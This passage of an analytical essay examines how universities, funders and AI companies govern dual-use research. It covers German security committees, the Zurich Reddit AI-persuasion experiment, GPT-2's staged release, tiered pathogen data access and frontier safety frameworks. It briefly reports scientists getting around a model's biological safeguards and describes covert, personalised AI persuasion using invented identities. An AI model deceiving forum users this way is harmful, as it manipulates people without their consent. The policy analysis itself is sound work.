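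Grinbaum and Adomaitis's criteria avoid the problem of a list of pathogens but are too broad for screening. For instance, Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt the category for pathogens that resist treatment or evade detection to cover unpredictable or undetectable behaviour in digital systems, which would apply to nearly every large model. To be useful, the criteria would need thresholds, such as a minimum improvement over the tools attackers already have.

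In Hattab's first phase, the institution identifies possible dual-use research. In the second, it weighs the project's risks against its benefits, and in the third, it reviews the project repeatedly and reaches a decision. Repeated review suits AI because a model's abilities may become clear only after training. However, the second phase depends on estimating how much AI adds to biological danger, and Hattab acknowledges that experts still disagree about this.

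Kaffee and colleagues' checklist asks researchers to state the intended use of their work and to consider whether others could use it for purposes such as surveillance or disinformation. It costs almost nothing, so even a student with no grant can use it, but nobody has to read the answers. Bernstein and colleagues observe that voluntary tools reach only the people who choose to use them, who are probably already thinking about misuse.

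The Partnership on AI recommends dividing the work more widely, with researchers disclosing more in their papers, research leaders examining consequences earlier, and conferences considering those consequences in peer review. It also recommends that leaders commend researchers who identify possible harms. An institution could start doing this immediately, and it might weaken the culture of silence that Williams-Jones describes.

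### A protein-design model under review

This example applies Stanford's review procedure, with some elements from the other instruments, to an invented project. A university laboratory asks for $75,000 to train an AI model that designs small proteins. The proteins would bind to bacterial toxins and disable them, and doctors might one day use them as antidotes. The team plans to publish the model, its code and its training data.

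The principal investigator writes in a one-page statement that someone could use the model to design more dangerous toxins, but that this is unlikely because an attacker would still have to make the protein in a laboratory. The investigator also states the principle that developers should discourage harmful uses of design tools, and commits to releasing the model under a licence that forbids such uses.

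Some of the toxins are on the list, so under a policy like Van Andel's the investigator would have to consider the nine outcomes. Since the project aims to block toxins, not create them, the investigator might honestly conclude that none of the outcomes is likely, and then nobody else would check the proposal for misuse. The university has tied its review to funding, however, so the proposal goes to the panel once it has passed the scientific review.

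One reader, a protein engineer, gives it a concern score of 2 because published models can already do similar things. The other, a political scientist, gives it a 4 and asks how a licence would stop someone who intends to break the law. The chairs put the project on the agenda for the panel's meeting. Nobody at the meeting knows what an attacker would find difficult, so the chairs consult a biosecurity specialist from outside the university.

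The specialist is more worried about the data than the antidotes. To train the model, the team has collected measurements showing which changes to a toxin leave it active. Publishing them in one place could save an attacker a lot of work, and the statement didn't mention them. The panel asks the team what it needs to release and who will test the finished model.

The team first considers dropping the measurements from training, but that would make the model much worse at designing antidotes, so the team proposes controlled access instead. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a similar arrangement. Sensitive data and code are sorted into tiers by hazard, an expert committee vets requests for them, and approved users sign agreements before receiving anything. The team will publish its paper and a summary of the results, and other scientists will have to apply for the rest. As a result,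 honest researchers will wait longer to check the findings, and some won't bother.

The panel also wants to review the project again, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The team agrees to test the model before release, with tests the specialist helps choose, and to send the results to the chair. If the model proves good at designing toxins, the team will return to the panel before giving anyone access. All of this goes into the addendum. The panel recommends the project, and the funding programme releases the money.

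The panel didn't settle whether similar models elsewhere make these precautions pointless, as the engineer argued. It decided that controlled access required little enough effort to be worth having either way. The panel also can't inspect the laboratory's computers, so if a student copies the measurements to a public website, or the team skips an awkward test, it will find out only if someone tells it.

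## Whether an institution can stop its own research

A committee that reviews research may have the power to advise, to delay or to forbid. If it can only advise, researchers hear its opinion and decide for themselves. If it can delay, they must answer its questions before the project starts or receives funding, as at Stanford. If it can forbid, its refusal is final, and researchers who proceed anyway face consequences.

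The same ethics committee can hold different powers over different projects, as *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) describes in German medicine. Doctors must consult a committee before any research that affects a person's body or mind, but under their professional code the committee only gives advice. A drug trial, however, can't begin until the committee has voted for it. A university may therefore have an ethics committee and still be unable to stop a particular project.

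A university that forbids a project can withhold its money, computers and name, but the researcher can still take the idea to another employer. This is easier in AI than in virology, because a virologist needs a secure laboratory, while many AI researchers need only data and rented computing power.

### The institution's stake in the decision

A university that reviews its own project stands to gain from that project. The grant pays salaries, a famous paper attracts students and further grants, and a company may pay to license the result. If someone later misuses the work, most of the harm falls on people outside the university. An institution can therefore benefit from a project that leaves the world worse off, even if everyone there acts in good faith. Salloch notes that committee members who are scientists have a conflict of their own, because they have a professional interest in advancing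 knowledge and work in a system that presses them to produce and publish new results.

Competition between institutions adds to the problem. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI, express this in a small model. Each institution chooses a level of restraint r, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), while its competitors' average restraint is r̄. Its payoff is

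β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

In this model, r is an institution's restraint and r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors. β measures the funding an institution can win by taking military work, γ the good reputation that restraint brings, and κ the losses it causes. An institution's best choice is r = (γ − βr̄)/2κ. If every institution chooses this way, they all settle at r = γ/(2κ + β), which is 0.15 with the paper's default values of β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6. Those values are invented, so 0.15 is not an estimate of how much restraint real institutions would show. The useful part of the model is the term β(1 − r)r̄, which makes military work more rewarding as competitors turn it down.

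Institutions also have a reason to refuse projects whose harm people could trace to them, since a scandal can drive away students and donors. This reason is much weaker for a published AI model, because a fraudster who downloads one is unlikely to say where it came from. Fear of scandal can also lead an institution to block research that is harmless but unpopular.

When a university approves its own project, an outsider can't tell whether it did so because the reviewers judged the project safe or because of the project's value to the university. This conflict of interest doesn't show that a particular decision was wrong.

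### Germany's choice in 2014

Germany publicly debated whether scientists should oversee dual-use research themselves. In 2011, work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily set off an international dispute. *Militärforschung* (2026), an interview with the gastroenterologist and research official Britta Siegmund, dates the public debate to 2012. Two national bodies then gave competing advice within weeks of each other.

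The German Ethics Council, which advises the parliament and the federal government, reported in May 2014. According to Salloch, it recommended better teaching, a national code of conduct, and a law that would define dual-use research of concern and require researchers to consult a national commission about it. Several members wanted to go further and create a federal authority whose approval researchers would need.

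In June the DFG and the Leopoldina published recommendations on research risks, which the DFG still promotes. The two organisations asked researchers to go beyond obeying the law by weighing the risk of misuse themselves and, in individual cases, suspending a project or not starting it. They asked institutions to write ethics rules and set up local committees for ethics in security-relevant research, known by their German initials as KEFs. DFG's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research* records that they also offered to create a joint advisory body, which first met in February 2015.

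*Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), the Joint Committee's fifth report, explains why the two organisations prefer self-control. It argues that further laws could control the risks only to a limited extent, because research methods change constantly and people can rarely predict with certainty what a result will lead to. This is a good argument against a statute that lists forbidden techniques. It is weaker against the Ethics Council's main proposal, because a national commission could judge each case on its merits, just as a local committee does, and a law can require that procedure without predicting what scientists will discover.

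Germany settled on self-governance by research institutions, at least for research that no existing law covered. It already had binding rules on pathogens and genetic engineering, which apply to companies as well as universities, and it enforces European export controls. Fewer such rules cover AI research. The European Union's AI Act exempts models that developers build and use only for research, so a local committee may be the only body that asks about misuse before an AI project begins.

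### What the local committees do

The Joint Committee writes model rules, surveys the local committees and advises its two parent organisations, but it doesn't rule on projects. It usually has twelve members, who are researchers from various fields serving three-year terms. Individual cases stay with the institution doing the work, although the Leopoldina can appoint a special expert group for a case that a local committee can't handle. The Leopoldina, the DFG and four other large research organisations pay for the Joint Committee's office. The committee therefore depends on German science for its money while reporting on how well German science governs itself, though its reports are fairly frank about the weaknesses.

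A case normally begins with the researcher. Under the Joint Committee's model rules, researchers "should seek advice" before starting a project with significant security risks. At the University of Greifswald, they contact a committee with members from every group in the university. The university's *Committee for the Ethical Evaluation of Security-Relevant Research (KEF)* describes the advice as "on a peer level". The University of Giessen goes further and asks staff to declare whether a project has security-related aspects, possibly has them or has none. Giessen's commission can also act on information from third parties, so a doctoral student worried about a supervisor's project can take the concern there.

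The committee then takes between a week and three months. It may find nothing wrong, set conditions or advise against the project. Some committees have told biologists to hold back parts of a publication, or to bring risky results on potentially pandemic pathogens back for another assessment before publishing. Some recommended a higher laboratory safety level than the state authority had required. This is evidence for self-governance, since local reviewers who knew the work were stricter than the government.

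The committees' votes are only advisory. In their preface to the fifth report, the presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina write that the individual researcher decides whether to pursue a project. A negative vote has practical force mainly when someone else, such as a funder, asks to see it. The DFG wants applicants to attach the committee's statement if their university's rules require them to consult one. The federal research ministry has a similar rule in its calls for international projects on the bioeconomy and quantum technology. Applicants must involve their institution's committee in advance, if it has one, and document the result. This exception gives institutions an odd incentive not to have a committee, because their applicants can then skip a step.

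The higher education laws of four German states, Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein, require the involvement of research ethics committees. But a duty to involve a committee doesn't by itself give it the power to refuse.

### Few cases and fewer refusals

By September 2024, Germany had at least 122 of these committees or comparable bodies, which advised more than 300 research institutions. Most of the institutions relied on a specialised committee, and just over a third on an ordinary ethics committee with an extended remit. The Leopoldina also reports that the committees discussed 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and gave a wholly negative vote in nine of them, or about 7%. The 124 cases amount to roughly one known case per committee in eight years.

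The true number is higher, because only about half of the institutions' contact persons answered the latest survey, which covered 2022 and 2023. The survey reached institutions with 59 committees, and only 11 of these committees reported cases, for a total of 30. They approved at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions, and rejected two. The Joint Committee has since produced another report, announced in DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026), so the totals have probably risen.

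Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of serious concern is a rare exception in universities. The small number of cases is consistent with that, but it could also mean that researchers don't know about the system. Contact persons in the survey estimated their own committee's visibility at less than 50% on average, and a quarter put it below 30%. The committees can't count projects that nobody brings to them, so the figures don't show which explanation matters more.

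Both of the outright refusals in 2022 and 2023 concerned the people involved. In one, the committee judged that an energy research project was clearly an arms collaboration. In the other, the Chinese partners were known to work with their country's military. A reviewer can often look up a partner's military ties but can only guess how a method will be used in the future. A system that relies on such checks will therefore be better at stopping suspicious collaborations than dangerous research by reputable teams.

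Nobody has published a count of the AI cases. Two of the 30 projects came from computer science, but the survey doesn't list a field for 15 others, and a biology or engineering project can also use AI. The committees have begun to prepare for such cases. The computer science department at the University of Hamburg asks about dual use on its ethics form, and the Joint Committee includes a specialist in machine learning theory. Some members also tested the committee's guiding questions in a simulated review of the drug-discovery experiment. The exercise was reasonable, but it didn't test whether a committee could find the danger, because the members already knew what it was.

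### Where a profession's authority ends

Salloch's objection is more basic than a shortage of cases. Society lets doctors and scientists govern much of their own conduct because they know things outsiders don't, so she argues that their authority extends only as far as their expertise. A committee of scientists, lawyers and ethicists can judge whether an experiment is sound and protects its participants. But judging whether the experiment would help a terrorist also requires knowledge of attackers that researchers usually lack, and Salloch doubts that security agencies could easily share secret information with the committee.

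She adds that professional ethics exists mainly to govern a profession's own members. Scientists can discipline a colleague who breaks their code, but the person who misuses a published result will usually be an outsider who never agreed to the code.

Salloch was writing about research ethics committees in biomedicine, and a specialised committee can easily address part of this objection by recruiting people who understand security. The University of Mannheim's ethics committee, for example, calls in two extra members with relevant expertise when a case raises security questions. But once outsiders supply the crucial knowledge, this is no longer purely professional self-control, which is close to Salloch's point.

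Secrecy is harder to remedy, because no intelligence service is likely to brief 122 university committees on what a particular group is trying to build. This problem matters most for weapons and attacks on important computer systems, and less for AI-written fraud, where the police and banks can advise a committee openly.

Salloch recommends combining self-governance with legal regulation rather than leaving all oversight to officials. Scientists would teach their students about misuse and advise colleagues who already see a risk in their work, while the law would govern the most dangerous fields.

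### The reply from academic freedom

Supporters of self-governance can answer that the power to stop research is safer with a scientific committee than with a government, even if the committee knows less about security. The German constitution protects freedom of research, and a government that can forbid dangerous research might also forbid research that embarrasses it. Scientists who review one another have more reason to value open inquiry than a government does.

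Salloch accepts that academic freedom is valuable and that a liberal state needs important reasons to restrict it. She draws on the ethicist Nicholas G. Evans to examine the limits of that freedom. If it is valuable for its own sake, it still has to be weighed against preventing mass deaths, which can easily outweigh it. If it is valuable because it helps science progress, the case for it depends largely on how much freedom science needs. Researchers can often confirm a result, for instance, without making every dangerous detail public.

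The reply also doesn't answer Salloch's point about expertise, because a reason to distrust the state isn't evidence that a university committee can judge a security threat. It shows only that replacing the committee would have a drawback. That drawback may well be reason enough to keep the committee when a project has a remote chance of modest harm, but it is hard to see how it could be when a project could start an epidemic.

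Academic freedom also protects researchers from their own universities. Some German universities have adopted "civil clauses", promising to do only civilian research, and legal scholars have repeatedly pointed out that these are hard to reconcile with academic freedom. Supporters of self-governance who invoke academic freedom against the state therefore have to accept that it limits institutions too. Applied strictly, it would let an institution do little more than advise, which is roughly the power the German committees have.

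Governments sometimes want more research. In early 2024, the Bavarian government presented a draft law that would ban civil clauses and oblige universities to cooperate with the armed forces on request when national security required it. In that case, the university's freedom to refuse a project needed protection.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A case at the University of Zurich shows what can happen when a committee sees a problem but can only advise. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers there secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used another AI model to guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from earlier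 posts, so that they could tailor the argument to that person.

The research was dual-use. To defend against AI persuasion, forums need to know how well it works, but a propagandist would find the same results useful. In their draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

According to the university, an ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, seven months before the experiment began. The committee called the study exceptionally challenging and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers still posted undisclosed AI comments, which the forum's rules prohibited. They could do so because the committee's recommendations were not legally binding. The forum's moderators also said the team had switched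 to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after finishing it. When the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but the committee said it had no authority to prevent publication. In April 2025 the moderators made the matter public. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action, and amid the outcry the researchers decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

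The committee raised most of the objections that the public would raise a year later, and it did so while the researchers could still have easily changed the design. But it had no way to make them change it. Angry volunteers and a company's lawyers had more influence on publication than the university's reviewers.

The case is limited evidence about dual-use review. The committee was mainly worried about the people on the forum, and its published concerns don't include the risk that propagandists might copy the method. Even a binding vote would not have been enough, because somebody would also have had to notice when the researchers changed the experiment.

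### A veto over transfer and deployment

In March 2026, Sahoo and colleagues proposed giving institutions a binding power of refusal. They argue that AI researchers now produce plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments but have almost no authority to act on them. They call the result "organized irresponsibility", in which everyone involved can disclaim control while the harm continues. For example, a researcher can say that the university licensed the software, while the university blames the company that sold it and the company blames its customer.

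They also express this charge as a formula. If n organisations share responsibility for a technology, and each one after the first cooperates with probability α, then the enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/n. With six organisations and α at 0.95, the share is about 13%. With a veto, it is 100% by assumption. The formula therefore illustrates why long chains of responsibility are a problem, but it provides no evidence that a veto would solve it.

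Sahoo and colleagues also warn of "laundering", where an organisation treats the paperwork of ethical review as a substitute for changing its decision. The Zurich study fits this description fairly well, because the researchers went through a review and still went ahead with the parts that most worried the reviewers.

The proposed veto would apply to the transfer and deployment of research, but not to inquiry or publication. For example, a university could refuse to license a face-recognition system to a particular buyer, but couldn't forbid its staff to study face recognition. It could use the veto only when there was a credible, documented risk of a kind listed in advance. The list might include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities, and violations of international humanitarian law.

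In the paper's sample charter, a university committee of eight would have the power to stop research. Its members would be three faculty researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative could start a case. The committee would have 30 days to decide, would need five votes for a veto, and would publish its reasons. Researchers could appeal to a separate board with external experts, and the committee would reconsider each veto every year. The proposal also includes protection from retaliation, without which a junior member might hesitate to vote against a powerful colleague's contract.

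The committee's voting rule is sensible because the five members who aren't faculty researchers could impose a veto by themselves, so the researchers couldn't protect one another's projects without help. But the charter doesn't say that the ethicists and the lawyer must come from outside the university. If the university employs them, six of the eight members work for the institution that wants the contract. Affected communities would also hold only two seats, which falls short of the paper's own principle that they should lead such bodies.

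Limiting the veto to transfers gives the committee something definite to examine and a moment at which to refuse, because a transfer usually involves a contract and a named recipient. It also removes much of the objection based on academic freedom, since researchers can still investigate and publish what they like.

Publication and transfer are often the same event in AI, because a team that posts its code and trained model alongside a paper has given them to everybody. A veto that covers such releases restricts something many researchers regard as part of publishing, but one that exempts them misses one of the main ways AI research spreads. Sahoo and colleagues don't settle the question. They exempt publication in principle, but their sample grant condition requires a committee to review research on autonomous systems before publication. A veto that exempts inquiry also wouldn't have stopped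 the Zurich experiment, where people objected to the research itself.

A university that voluntarily creates a veto committee can also overrule or abolish it when offered a large enough contract. Sahoo and colleagues say that universities could adopt vetoes without any new government authority, and they cite nuclear inspections, institutional review boards and export controls as proof that vetoes can work, but governments back all three. A funder could make a committee harder to overrule or abolish by requiring it as a condition of grants, which is one of the routes the paper suggests.

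### Ways around the veto

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that people could evade such a veto. A user can download a model, modify it and redistribute it beyond the university's control. A buyer can lie about the intended use, or operate in a country where the licence is hard to enforce. No licence can restrict the underlying scientific knowledge. A university could also set up a committee that formally satisfies a funder but is too weak to refuse anything.

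In one of the paper's examples, the committee can veto research that applies directly to autonomous weapons only if one of three conditions also holds: a defence agency funded the work, a defence organisation has approached the researcher, or the publication explicitly discusses weapons. A researcher who has civilian funding and has not been approached could also avoid a veto by leaving weapons out of the paper. The rule would penalise researchers who write openly about misuse, even though early detection depends on their doing so.

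A hostile government might also capture the committee and use it to suppress research into its own conduct. Sahoo and colleagues rely on narrow triggers, appeals and publicity to prevent this. They argue that the risk is worth taking because the alternative is no governance and certain further militarisation. That overstates the lack of governance, since export controls already restrict some transfers. Their argument also treats military use as harmful in general, whereas Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert point out that it isn't automatically misuse, for example when a democracy defends itself. Two committees could apply the same veto rule to the same contract and reach different decisions because one regards the buyer as a threat and the other as an ally.

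## Withholding results and limiting access

When a project is finished, the institution has to decide how much of it to share, and this is often the last decision it controls. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory remarks in the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), part of the record of a US workshop on publishing computational biological research, that "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control".

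An institution that doesn't want to publish everything can cut details, delay the release, train a model without hazardous data, give access only to people it has vetted, or keep the work for its own staff. Universities and AI companies both have these options, but a company can also sell access to a model without handing over a copy.

### Cutting details out of a paper

Redaction removes the details someone would need to repeat a dangerous result. The finding stays public, but honest scientists can't fully check it or build on it either.

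Withholding results at publication also comes late. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, told the workshop that the publication stage is "way too late" to stop dangerous work. Imperiale sat on the US advisory board that reviewed the 2011 bird flu papers and at first recommended withholding the mutations. The journals, the researchers and the NIH didn't follow that advice. After the dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to review worrying manuscripts. By the time of the workshop, it had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity.

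Reviewers may disagree about what to cut. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, described a project with Microsoft that found AI could disguise proteins from some of the software DNA companies use to screen orders. According to the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025), reviewers' opinions of the draft report varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because information was removed until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they were effective weapons.

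EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that builds AI models of proteins, had an easier time getting its outside reviewers to agree, perhaps because it had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. Limiting a review this way makes it manageable but leaves out risks that appear later. Another participant warned that information can be harmless when published but become dangerous as other technology improves.

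Redaction works better for papers than for working AI systems. Brase pointed out that it is hard to release only part of a tool for designing biological molecules, because a person either has access to it or doesn't. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that many people who build these tools don't care about publications and just post their models online, so no editor can ask for cuts.

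### Delaying a release: GPT-2

Delaying a release gives other people time to prepare, provided nobody else releases the same thing first. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, which could continue a few lines of text with several fairly coherent paragraphs. On 14 February it released only the smallest of the four versions it had trained, with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the larger versions, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training code and the dataset. In May it called this plan "staged release" and said larger versions would follow as people studied the effects of the earlier ones.

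Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI handled the release of GPT-2. OpenAI's staff were unsure how dangerous the model was, and they also wanted to set a precedent. A senior employee told Shevlane that progress would keep getting faster, and that researchers who didn't change their publishing habits while the danger still seemed "like a big joke" wouldn't be ready when it was real.

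OpenAI first had to identify an ability that was both risky and new. AI usually advances in small steps across many papers, so critics could easily say that GPT-2 was not a significant advance. One researcher mocked the decision to withhold the model by pointing out that it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. Other researchers saw the warning as a boast, because a laboratory that calls its model dangerously capable also claims credit for a breakthrough.

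Shevlane's main finding is that staged release depended on cooperation from other laboratories. The methods were public, the training text came from the internet, and the computing would have cost about $25,000 to $50,000. Hundreds of research groups publish at the big AI conferences, and universities have little power to stop their staff from publishing particular work.

Some groups did cooperate. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, said it wouldn't release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The chip maker NVIDIA withheld an 8.3-billion-parameter model but published the code for training it. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team didn't release the largest version publicly, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after searching for their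 names on Google. Grover's lead author thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because defenders couldn't study them.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy described possible misuses to him, but he still leaned towards releasing it. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. What mattered, the researcher argued, was that the field should get used to respecting caution before more dangerous models arrived. Leahy agreed at once and kept the model to himself. (It also turned out to be much worse than he had thought.)

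Two graduate students at Brown University released a model comparable to the full GPT-2 in August, and a team at Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, and the senior employee admitted that these models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane judges staged release a partial success, because about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model like the largest GPT-2.

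All these projects had trained their models on Google's cloud service. Google gave Leahy free computing that he valued at about $43,000. The Brown students used $500,000 worth, though one of them thought a careful team could have done the work for under $10,000. Shevlane attributes Google's support to its competition with NVIDIA. Programmers have to adapt the code for a large model to a particular type of chip, so every copy of GPT-2 trained on Google's chips made it easier for others to use those chips. One of the students recalled that the Google team was happy to help but wanted them to release the model quietly.

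It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI reported in November that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been very useful to propagandists. The episode is better evidence about cooperation, which is easier when fewer people can copy a model. GPT-3, the next model in the series, took roughly ten times as much computing to train, so most students could not have copied it.

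### Leaving dangerous data out of training

An institution can also train a model without the dangerous data and then release it. Before EvolutionaryScale published its protein model ESM3, it removed millions of viral sequences from the training data, including some from pathogens that the US government controls. Nick Sofroniew, who works there, told the National Academies workshop that the model kept most of its usefulness but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness (roughly, how well a variant of a virus survives and spreads). Vaccine researchers want that ability too, so the omission made the model less useful to them.

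Leaving data out of a model's training gives limited protection if people can download both the model and the data, because they may be able to teach the model what its developers left out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (February 2026) describes an experiment on Evo 2, a model of genomes. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Several of the paper's authors trained the model further on viruses that infect people. It then did better than the original at predicting the sequences of human viruses it hadn't seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

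The paper proposes controlling the data instead, using five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The examples in this table are simplified.

| Level | Kind of data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| BDL-2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with an accredited identity |
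| BDL-3 | Measurements of transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion, in virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a specific use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced forms of those traits, in families that could cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening beforehand |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that a checker had approved. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. For AI, the environment would also have to stop people from taking away models trained on the most hazardous data. Such an environment would be expensive because training a large model needs far more computing than a typical health study. The paper recommends that Congress fund a shared platform so that small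 laboratories can comply.

Institutions would keep part of the oversight. The principal investigator would classify the data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund science, would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal. The rules would cover companies as well as government grantees, and restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. The paper calls complete self-regulation "likely inappropriate" because institutions may not be objective enough about research they oversee.

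The scheme's advantage is that it acts before a model exists, while the institution still knows exactly what data it holds. Its main weakness is that the levels rest on an uncertain scientific assumption that training a model on measurements of what a virus does is more dangerous than training it on the virus's genetic sequence alone. The paper acknowledges that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences only, and that the levels would need revision if this approach works well in general. The rules would also apply only to new data, not to the viral sequences already online.

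### Giving access to vetted users

Vetted access lets an institution share a hazardous tool with some people and refuse others. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, recommended to the workshop that developers match restrictions to a tool's risk. They would publish low-risk tools openly. For riskier ones, they would keep the model on their own computers and let users send it requests, so they could monitor use and revoke access.

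The workshop's participants disagreed about how practical this is. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, thought tiered access would be fairly easy to build and that the hard question was who should run it. She didn't want to leave it to researchers. Yassif said academics and small start-ups can't afford such systems without help from government funders. Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* raised the question of fairness and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. A small laboratory in a poor country may give up on an application for access that a large company can spend weeks on.

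Vetting also has to be good enough to catch people who lie. The Grover team's Google search would have stopped very few of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its models' biological safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions. The company didn't assert that they meant any harm. Anthropic could investigate because the models run on computers it controls, but a developer who has published a model for download usually can't tell who is using it.

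### How frontier safety frameworks lead to release decisions

AI companies make many of these choices under their frontier safety frameworks. They set a threshold for each dangerous capability and promise that, if a model reaches it in testing, they will add safeguards, limit who can use the capability, or withhold the model.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In the framework's April 2025 version, "critical" was the highest level and required safeguards even while a model was in development. OpenAI said it would still release Astra broadly, but would at first limit its most powerful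 cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), which reports the model's safety tests, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

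Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its framework, when a model reaches one, the company reviews the argument that the model is safe enough before launching it publicly.

A company's published framework is a promise to itself and the public, except where a law holds the company to it. The company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can still check a company's decision against its framework, which they can't do when a university approves its own project in private. But companies face strong pressure to read a borderline result generously. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing initial public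 offerings that could break records.

### The 2026 cryptography discoveries

Tests of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secure. The first disclosure was fairly easy to handle. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a much better attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which show that information is authentic. A team that included Leiden researchers developed HAWK, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

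HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to halve HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography.

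Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so Anthropic could publish the full attack, with code, without endangering users. It had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and given advance copies to the US government and companies. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is already replacing its old encryption and is still choosing the replacements.

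Anthropic's announcement ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in a system already in use. That question soon arose in practice. On 30 November the company published another result, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards already chosen for post-quantum cryptography. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) described the attack as far from practical and the standards as still secure. But the companies had also found weaknesses that they weren't publishing.

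Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe what followed. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, called for old encryption to be replaced faster, starting immediately, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

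The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). According to the report, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. At that point neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

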